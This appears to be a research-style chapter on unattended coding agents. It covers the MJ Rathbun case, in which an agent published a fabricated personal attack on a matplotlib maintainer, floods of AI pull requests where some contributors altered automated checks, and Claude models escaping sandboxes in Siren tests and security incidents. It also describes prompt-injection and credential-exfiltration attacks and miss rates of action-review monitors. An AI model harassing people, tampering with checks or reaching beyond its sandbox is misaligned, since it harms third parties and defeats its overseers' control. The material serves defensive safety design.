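There appears to be no public case of an attacker altering a coding agent's schedule in this way. The nearest evidence is in *Agents of Chaos*, where agents set up open-ended background jobs for outsiders. Still, an owner who finds a malicious comment should also check the agent's notes and scheduled jobs, because deleting the comment won't remove anything the agent has already saved.

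## What have unattended agents done to other people's projects?

An unattended agent can also harm people other than its owner. When Summer Yue's agent deleted emails, they were her own. But suppose the nightly dependency check finds that a new library version crashes because of a bug in the library. The agent might then open a pull request in the library's project, and volunteers would have to read it. People who receive work from someone else's agent can't change its prompt or turn it off.

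### The MJ Rathbun case

The best-documented case began in February 2026 with matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Its volunteer maintainers were struggling with a surge of low-quality contributions from coding agents. They had therefore begun to require that all new code have a human in the loop who could show that they understood the changes, according to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts by maintainer Scott Shambaugh.

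On 10 February, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a change to make part of matplotlib faster. Benchmarks suggested a speed-up of roughly 36%, according to NDTV's *AI bot tries to publicly shame developer after its code gets rejected*. Shambaugh closed the pull request. In the second post, he explains that the project had set the task aside for beginners. He had spent longer describing the problem and measuring the possible gain than he would have spent writing the code, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it.

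The agent commented that reviewers should "judge the code, not the coder" and published an article of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. It had looked up his past contributions and personal information. It accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and it invented some of the details. A second article listed lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back". The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

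Shambaugh noticed the attack quickly and spent hours that day drafting a public reply. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to its article. Ars Technica then covered the story with AI-generated, made-up quotes attributed to Shambaugh, and later withdrew the article. The maintainers concluded that the speed-up was too fragile and depended too much on the machine running the code, so they wouldn't have merged it from anyone.

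### What the operator had scheduled

The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month. Their statement appears in Shambaugh's fourth post, which the AI Incident Database reprinted. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific open-source projects, and to set up cron reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions on GitHub, finding new projects, opening pull requests and responding to issues. The agent managed these reminders itself. The operator had also told it to blog often about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. The agent was therefore already publishing articles routinely without review before it contacted matplotlib.

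The operator describes their supervision as "five to ten word replies". When the agent mentioned a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Unlike many unattended agents, this one had someone to ask and apparently did, but the operator told it to stop asking.

GitHub's records support part of this account. In the third post, Shambaugh reports that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into that period. The regular activity is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't show who decided on the attack, because the operator could have ordered it with a single message. No outsider has seen the agent's logs, so it's also unclear whether a timed check for mentions started the run that produced the article.

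| Question | Public evidence | What rests on the operator's word |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | The pull request, comments and articles | Nothing important |
| Did it run on a schedule? | Regular activity for 59 hours | It created and managed its own cron reminders |
| How closely did anyone supervise it? | The attack stayed online after the apology | The operator sent only short replies |
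| Who decided on the attack? | Nothing conclusive | The operator neither ordered the article nor read it first |
| What was in its personality file? | The agent and the operator published matching text, although the agent's copy lacked the last few lines | This version was in use at the time |

The personality file, SOUL.md, described the agent as important and "a scientific programming God!" Its instructions were to have strong opinions, support free speech and push back against humans or AIs that tried to intimidate it. Under one rule, the agent could not be an "asshole" or leak private information, but everything else was "fair game". The file contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

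OpenClaw's default version of this file invites the agent to edit it, and the agent rereads it in each new session. The operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added, but mentions that the agent spent time on Moltbook early on. If the agent did add those lines, an edit made in one run affected its behaviour in every later run.

Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction at 75%, that the operator ordered or approved it at 20%, and that a human pretended to be an agent at 5%. He favours the first explanation because the long articles appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them, and their style differed from the operator's. But the operator is anonymous, could have invented the file, and could have sent the agent instructions at any time. Shambaugh also thinks the exact explanation matters little,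 because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace whichever explanation is true. It matters more to anyone considering running an agent on a schedule, since an attack that the operator ordered would be little evidence about the risks of leaving an agent alone.

The operator defends the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could help scientific software. They ran the agent in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected the operator's own data, but no similar safeguard limited what the agent could publish about other people. When the agent told the operator about the negative reactions, they replied "you should act more professional". The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

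The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. During that time it continued to submit code to other projects. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and its GitHub account was inactive by the time of his fourth post. No automatic limit seems to have stopped it.

### What a submission costs the people who receive it

Agents rarely attack a maintainer publicly. Much more often, they send more work than people can review. Suppose 300 developers schedule the same dependency check, and all their agents find the same bug in a library on the same night. If each agent sends a fix, each developer spends little time, but the maintainer receives 300 fixes for one bug and needs 25 hours to review them at five minutes each.

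*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular GitHub projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as "slop" or something similar. After the researchers removed false matches by hand, 1,786 remained, sent by 1,074 accounts. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026 and stayed near that level through July.

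Almost all of these pull requests (97.9%) were closed without being merged, half of them within about six hours. Maintainers closed 90% of them, and bots or the contributors closed the rest. Maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases. When they did give one, common reasons included violations of the project's AI policy, changes that made no sense, and duplicates of other pull requests. Some contributors had changed or removed the project's automated checks so that their code would pass, much as agents do when they tamper with tests.

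Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any of these pull requests, and two projects, transformers and click, received 42% of them. But the search would have missed every project that closes such work without calling it slop, so the true numbers are higher. Maintainers may also sometimes have blamed AI for an inexperienced person's mistakes. Only 4.1% of authors protested, which suggests that most either accepted the decision or never looked at the pull request again.

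*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) compared the number of pull requests in 294 projects with what earlier trends predicted. After AI tools came into use, the projects together received about 520 more a week than expected. If each took 20 minutes to review, that would be 173 extra hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs. People who contributed only once sent about 6% more pull requests than expected, and the share that projects merged was 18% lower. Part of that drop may be because overworked reviewers become less patient and merge fewer pull requests from genuine newcomers.

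None of these figures separates scheduled agents from people who prompt an agent by hand or paste in its output. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects that many contributors want their GitHub profiles to impress employers. They can ask a model to list interesting projects, find problems in them and submit fixes, without using the software themselves. They could also schedule an agent to do this every night, and MJ Rathbun's operator describes giving it similar instructions.

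### How projects have responded

Raskin and colleagues found a wide range of AI rules in the projects they studied. Some of these rules would exclude an unattended agent altogether.

| Project | Rule | Could an unattended run comply? |
|---|---|---|
| freqtrade | Contributors must disclose the use of AI | Yes, if the stored prompt tells the agent to |
| transformers | No AI in a first contribution | Only on behalf of an established contributor |
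| matplotlib | A person who understands the change must be involved | Only if someone checks the work before the agent sends it |
| typescript-eslint | A person must write the description | No |
| pip-tools | No automatic submission of pull requests | No |
| click | No generative AI | No |

Such rules depend partly on contributors' honesty, and only 13.9% of the pull requests in the study disclosed AI use at the start, with another 1.6% disclosing it after a maintainer asked. Some projects therefore check for other things, such as proof of testing. On the browser extension refined-github, a bot closes pull requests without such proof and asks human contributors to add a screenshot or video.

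Others have restricted who can contribute. The code-hosting site Codeberg has banned contributions generated by language models, while GitHub now lets maintainers accept pull requests only from people they have already added to the project. The maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. Chiang (2026) argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that such limits reduce the volume of contributions but don't solve the problem of trust. In two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the malicious releases came from developer accounts that people already trusted. A scheduled agent using an established developer's account would also pass a check based on trusted accounts.

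### The case for accepting agents' work

Strict rules also turn away useful fixes. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests it receives involve AI. De Icaza writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that the early ones treated symptoms and weren't worth merging, but that over the past year most have come close to a correct solution. Users previously sent mostly bug reports, which could wait until de Icaza had a free evening, but now many can also send a plausible fix.

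De Icaza's least useful example resembles a scheduled agent. Somebody had set an agent to fix all of SwiftTerm's open issues in rapid succession in a separate copy of the project. The fixes weren't worth merging, but the person never submitted them, so de Icaza had no obligation to review them and looked at them only by choice. Anyone who wants to try an agent on someone else's project can also use a separate copy and keep the results there.

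Larger studies also show that agents' code is often acceptable. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests by agents and people from December 2024 to July 2025. Projects later reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, about half the human rate, and agents' code overall was less likely than people's to contain signs of a security weakness. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), projects merged 87.4% of pull requests from agents whose role wasn't disclosed, compared with 78.9% from humans. But within the same project, the agents' rate was four percentage points lower than the humans'. The agents' higher overall rate therefore seems to come from working more often in projects that merge most pull requests.

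These studies probably include many agents working for the projects' own developers, who know what the project needs and can answer questions about the code. They are weaker evidence about agents that contribute uninvited. A change can also be well written and still unwanted. Shambaugh objected to MJ Rathbun's pull request mainly because it took a learning task away from a beginner.

Projects may also have found ways to review more of this work. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests that received no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the human rate. But agents also write many of the reviews. Among the reviewed agent pull requests in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 57.6% had reviews only from agents and 8.1% only from humans.

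Some maintainers now prefer to run the agents themselves. MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* that Flue and tldraw refuse pull requests from outsiders, partly because AI writes most of them. At Vercel's AI SDK, which had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests by late June, a team of agents sorts incoming work, reproduces bugs and prepares fixes for a human to merge. If a project can generate its own fix, an outsider's most useful contribution may be a clear bug report. For the dependency check, that would mean telling the developer about the library's bug in the morning and letting them decide whether to report it.

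### Whose name is on the action

MJ Rathbun had its own GitHub account. Shambaugh could tell from its profile and website that it was an agent, but he had no way to find the person behind it. Claude Code's cloud tasks instead act through the owner's accounts, so a maintainer can see whom to contact but may not realise that an agent wrote the message.

| Account the agent uses | Can the recipient tell it is an agent? | Can they find the person responsible? |
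|---|---|---|
| Its own, with no named owner | Often, from the profile | No |
| The owner's | Only if the message says so | Yes |
| Its own, with a named owner | Yes | Yes |

Owners are more careful when an agent uses their account, because their own reputation is at stake. If the agent annoys a project's maintainers, they may no longer want the owner's contributions either. But this only works if the owner knows what the agent sent, and they may first hear about it from an angry reply.

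A maintainer who mistakes an agent for a beginner may also spend half an hour explaining how to improve its pull request. The agent's next run might use that explanation to correct the code, but no person learns from it unless the owner reads it. If the agent posts a rude or false comment, the maintainer can't tell whether the owner meant it, even if the owner says "my agent wrote that", because only the owner has the record of the run.

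A comment from MJ Rathbun's account disputed that its operator was responsible. It pointed out that the operator's guidance to stop arguing with maintainers came only after the attack, and claimed that an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. Shambaugh considers the comment confused, since it also said that the agent had deployed itself. The claim that operators can do little is certainly wrong. The operator could have asked to read articles before they were published, withheld access to the blog or switched the agent off, all of which were easier for the operator than for anyone at matplotlib.

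Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents, make their operators liable and let others trace their owners, and wants platforms to be required to enforce them. The rules would be hard to enforce on agents like MJ Rathbun, which run free software on personal computers. Owners who schedule agents under their own names can do much of this voluntarily by having the agent state in every public message that it is automated and that nobody has reviewed the text. Maintainers could then decide how much time to spend replying.

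## Which safeguards limit an agent when no human is present?

MJ Rathbun's operator limited the agent with a virtual machine and with rules in its personality file. The virtual machine protected the operator's files whatever the model did, but the rules worked only when the model interpreted and followed them correctly.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* similarly distinguishes between supervising what an agent does and limiting what it can access. Anthropic argues that any safeguard based on a model's judgment will sometimes fail, so enforced limits have to cap the damage. This applies especially when nobody is present to notice the failure.

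### Limits that hold whatever the model decides

In a February 2026 security exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into running a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier would have found nothing unusual. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions in the environment could have prevented the theft, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach. A developer who schedules a prompt copied from a website takes a similar risk on every run.

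Limits on files are the simplest to set. According to OpenAI in May 2026, a tool call in Codex's read-only mode fails if it needs to change a file, use the network or work with other apps. This mode suits runs that only report, such as a morning summary of failed tests. The pull request loop has to edit code, so it needs a mode that lets it change files only inside the project. A bad run can still damage the project, but not the developer's other files.

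Sandboxing can also make an agent more convenient. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that allowed changes only in the project and blocked the network by default, permission prompts fell by 84%.

Network limits are harder to get right, because an approved site may offer more functions than the developer intended to allow. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, was allowed to contact Anthropic's servers because it needs them to work. A security researcher showed that a malicious file could make it upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The file supplied the attacker's access key, and the network filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now blocks requests that don't carry the session's own key. The pull request loop has the same weakness, because it needs access to GitHub, where attackers can also have accounts.

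Credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it. In March 2026, OpenAI described a two-phase design for Codex's cloud service. A setup phase can use the network and secrets to install what the project needs. The service then removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts. Anthropic's cloud service, as the company described it in May, let owners store keys for the agent to use during the run. The dependency check could follow OpenAI's design if a setup script downloaded the list of new versions and the agent then worked offline.

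Defaults can grant an agent more access than its task needs. For example, every new Claude Code cloud task includes connectors until the owner removes them. An organisation can prevent some excess access centrally. The settings in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* restrict the company's own use of Codex to the read-only and workspace-only modes, so no employee can choose full access.

Restricting the agent to its own branches protects the main code, but many projects automatically run tests on each new version pushed to a branch, and those tests execute code the agent has just written. If the test system stores a password for publishing software, the agent's code may be able to read it, even though the agent itself never had access. Tests for an agent's branch should run without such passwords, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit the files that configure the tests.

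### When the sandbox has a hole

A sandbox can fail to contain an agent if someone misconfigures it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the real internet. These were hacking tests without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, so they don't show how often a coding agent would do the same. But a developer could make a similar configuration mistake. To check for one before relying on a sandbox, they can run a script inside it that tries to open a blocked website and read a file outside the project.

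O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, tested what Claude models do when a sandbox has a gap. They gave the models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful outside, such as a file or a credential. The tasks did not ask or authorise the models to leave the sandbox.

Newer models misuse outside resources much less often than earlier ones, but they still often reach outside their sandboxes. Misuse here means using an outside resource without reasonable authorisation. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios and misused what they found in 0.6% to 1.6%. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports misuse rates of 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

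The scenarios were deliberately tempting, so these rates don't predict how often a scheduled agent would leave a well-built sandbox. But sandbox escapes also happen outside Siren. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a sandbox flaw during a partner's tests to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

In Siren, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when the system message described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked access. The newest models still made an attempt in about 2% or fewer of the scenarios. An unattended agent should have such an instruction, which is easy to add.

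But it shouldn't be the only safeguard. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) examined OpenClaw's source code from March 2026 and found that it enforced the rules in SOUL.md only through the model's own interpretation. No separate check compared the agent's actions with the rules, so a carefully written prompt injection could override them. OpenClaw offered a sandbox, but it was off by default. Compaction can also remove an instruction as the conversation grows, but it can't unblock a network connection.

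### Reviewers that replace the approval prompt

Fixed rules don't cover every case, because whether an action is safe can depend on what the user asked for. Deleting a folder, for example, may be routine cleanup or a disaster. Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review use a second model, instead of a person, to judge such actions.

In auto mode, a classifier looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic said in August 2026 that the classifier checks whether a repository is public before the agent uploads code there, and whether unsaved work exists before a command that could discard it. Software also scans outside material for prompt injections. The classifier should never approve sending secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. If it blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way to continue.

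Auto-review checks only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which the sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, which would have ended the work in an overnight run.

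The table shows the published error rates. The March figures for auto mode come from gu-log (2026), a website that summarised Anthropic's launch results.

| Reviewer and date | What it reviewed | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 10,000 real actions | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond the request | 17% | Not applicable |
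| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not applicable |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands from the study of testers | 11% | Not applicable |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Not applicable |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Real requests that users had approved | Not applicable | 0.9% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic actions that went beyond the request | 9.7% | Not applicable |
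| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | Not applicable |

The 17% comes from nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%. The 0.7% covers only attacks that run outside code or send out data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, Auto-review missed 9.8%, although they considered many of the additional misses minor. The 0.9% may include some requests that users were wrong to approve. Anthropic's August article gives no newer rate for wrongly blocked actions.

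Auto mode did much worse in an independent stress test. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers varied how risky the environment was and how much each request could affect, from a single object to everything on a ticket. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. The test used Sonnet 4.6 and an early version of auto mode, and its scenarios were deliberately unusual. Still, it suggests that the classifier performs worst when it is unclear what the user has permitted, as can easily happen with a short stored prompt.

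Auto mode did better against prompt injection. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the models provided most of the protection. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the success rate was 19.03% with full access, and Auto-review reduced it to 5.83%. The test used the July versions of both tools, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

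A reviewer that misses 11% of dangerous actions can still make a nightly schedule much safer. In the earlier example, with a 0.5% chance of harm per run, it would cut the 30-day risk from 14% to 1.6%. But if the agent ran every 30 minutes, the 30-day risk would still be about 55%.

False alarms become a problem when dangerous actions are rare. Ge tested models that people could run on their own computers to check an agent's actions. If one action in 100 were malicious, only 22.7% of the actions that the best of these models blocked would be malicious. An overnight agent would spend much of its time working around blocks on harmless actions.

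Scheduled Codex runs normally don't ask for approval, so an owner who wants Auto-review has to use a policy that allows approval requests. With Auto-review on, OpenAI ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, so that a blocked agent doesn't keep making new requests all night.

### How GitHub separates the agent from its actions

GitHub's Agentic Workflows combine several of these safeguards in a system meant for agents without live supervision. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) starts from the assumption that the agent will try to misuse whatever access it has. With the additional detail in GitHub's *Security Architecture*, a run goes roughly as follows:

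1. A compiler turns the owner's written workflow into a fixed job with explicit permissions, and rejects settings that are too broad.
2. Software cleans the text of the issue or comment that started the run. Among other things, it converts HTML tags to harmless text and removes links to unapproved sites.
3. The agent works in a container with read-only access to GitHub. A firewall limits which sites it can reach, and other containers hold the credentials for GitHub and the model.
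4. When the agent tries to post a comment or open a pull request, the system stores the request instead of carrying it out.
5. After the agent exits, filters check the kind and number of requests and remove secrets. A second agent, which has no write access, looks for malicious code and passes or fails the result.
6. If the result passes, separate jobs carry out the requests, each with only the permissions it needs.

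For the dependency check, the owner could allow up to three pull requests per run and no comments. An agent that made mistakes could then send at most three bad pull requests in a night. By default, the system also ignores pull requests from forks (other people's copies of the project), according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*.

This design makes the agent less flexible, because it can't see the effect of a write and respond to it in the same run. GitHub also had to give the agent read access to much of the host machine's file system, since coding work needs compilers and other programs.

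The GitLost attack shows what these safeguards can miss. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* attributes it to a combination of permissions. The agent that read a stranger's issue could also read private repositories and post a public comment. The agent was allowed to post the comment, even though its contents should have stayed private. An agent that reads strangers' text and posts in public should therefore have access only to public information.

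### Containing and discovering a bad run

A limit on time, turns or spending stops a run that keeps working without making progress. It may also cut off useful work halfway through and leave the branch broken, so the next run needs a record of what was unfinished. Anthropic explained in May 2026 that cloud tasks use the same allowance as their owner's ordinary sessions. Without a separate limit, an unproductive overnight run could therefore leave the developer unable to use the agent in the morning. These limits can't prevent a destructive command in the first minute, and there appears to be no study of how much they reduce harm.

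A separate checking agent may notice mistakes that the working agent overlooks. In its guide to loops, Anthropic recommends a reviewer with a fresh context, because it won't be influenced by the first agent's reasoning. Macedo recommends using a different model whenever the check depends on judgment. GitHub's detection agent doesn't meet that standard by default, because it uses the same AI engine as the agent it checks.

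The evidence for checking agents' work is mixed. In Wynter's experiment, an external checker roughly doubled the share of acceptable repairs by Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, but the models in Cuadron and Gupta's study did little better than guessing when they judged finished code. Access to tools may explain part of the difference. OpenAI found that its code reviewer missed fewer problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run code. OpenAI also accepted somewhat more missed problems in exchange for fewer false alarms, so that developers wouldn't ignore the reviewer. That tradeoff makes sense if a person reads the code afterwards, but it is riskier if the reviewer makes the final decision.

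Isolated sessions stop a bad run from affecting the next one through the conversation, but they also make the agent forget useful decisions. Separate working copies of a project take up disk space until someone removes them. If runs share notes, a prompt injection or false claim in those notes can still affect later runs, so someone should occasionally read the files, or delete them and let the agent start again.

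Run records let people discover harm later, though they don't prevent it. Anthropic found one of its four security incidents in August 2026, about seven months after it happened, because the transcript still existed. An earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had not included that transcript. Records are less useful if the agent can change them. Ge found that OpenClaw kept its logs in an ordinary folder, where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete them.

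GitHub also records activity outside the agent, at the firewall and at the services that relay its requests. A developer can do something similar on a small scale by copying each log to a place the agent can't reach. Even a complete log may be hard to interpret, because a theft that uses the owner's credentials can look like a normal, authorised request.

### Decisions that should wait for a person

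Merging, deploying and deleting can be hard to undo, so it is reasonable to delay them until someone can review them in the morning. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, even with auto mode on. Waiting does little harm for a library upgrade, but it could matter if an urgent security fix arrives at 2 a.m.

People approve most individual commands without much thought, so it is better to give them a few decisions with enough context. Before deleting old branches, an agent could list them with their dates and authors. A person then approves the list, and a simple script deletes exactly those branches. Codex has a similarly narrow form of approval. If a user overrides an Auto-review denial, the approval covers only one retry of that exact action.

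Account permissions should also enforce the requirement for approval. If an agent is told to ask before merging but its account can merge, the safeguard still depends on the model following that instruction. Without merge permission, the agent has to wait for someone to approve the change.

### A safer version of the pull request loop

The developer from the first example could keep most of the loop's usefulness with these settings:

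| Setting | Choice | Failure it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A container with a separate copy of the project | Damage to personal files or unfinished work |
| Network | Only GitHub, the package server and the model provider | Sending data to other sites |
| Account | A separate GitHub account with access to this project only | Changes to other projects or in the developer's name |
| Branches | Write access only to the pull request's branch, enforced by GitHub | Unreviewed changes to the main code |
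| Automated tests | No publishing or deployment passwords, and no agent edits to the test setup | Theft of credentials through the tests |
| Connected services | None | Unwanted messages and ticket changes |
| Reviewer | Auto mode | Some destructive commands that the sandbox allows |
| Comments | A script passes on only comments from named colleagues | Instructions and false claims from strangers |
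| Schedule | Every 30 minutes, with a script that ends the loop at 7 a.m. or after a merge | Pointless runs |
| Spending | A fixed limit for the night | Runaway costs |
| Records | Full logs, copied outside the container | Problems that nobody can trace later |
| Merging | Only by a person | Faulty code reaching users |

Scheduling the agent every 30 minutes instead of every five reduces the maximum number of runs in eight hours from 96 to 16. A colleague may have to wait up to half an hour for a response, but the agent has fewer chances to make unnecessary changes.

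The stored prompt should also be more specific:

"Check pull request 1234. Fix failing tests and make the changes in the supplied comments. Don't edit existing tests. If a test contradicts the specification, leave it failing and explain why. If nothing needs doing, change nothing. After three failed attempts at one problem, record it in the notes and leave it for me. If you lack access to something, stop and report it."

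The agent may still misread this prompt, so the table's enforced settings cover the most serious failures. But these settings also have gaps. For example, a prompt injection, perhaps in a file from a newly installed library, could give the agent the password to an attacker's GitHub account and get it to send the project's code there. To protect valuable private code, the developer could route GitHub traffic through software that accepts only the agent's own credentials, as Anthropic did for Cowork.

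The most likely remaining problem is an ordinary mistake in the code. Suppose the colleague asks for a clearer error message at two in the morning, and the agent writes one that shows customers the name of an internal server. The change stays inside the project, follows a trusted person's request and passes every test, so none of these settings would block it. The developer has to notice the mistake when reading the pull request in the morning.
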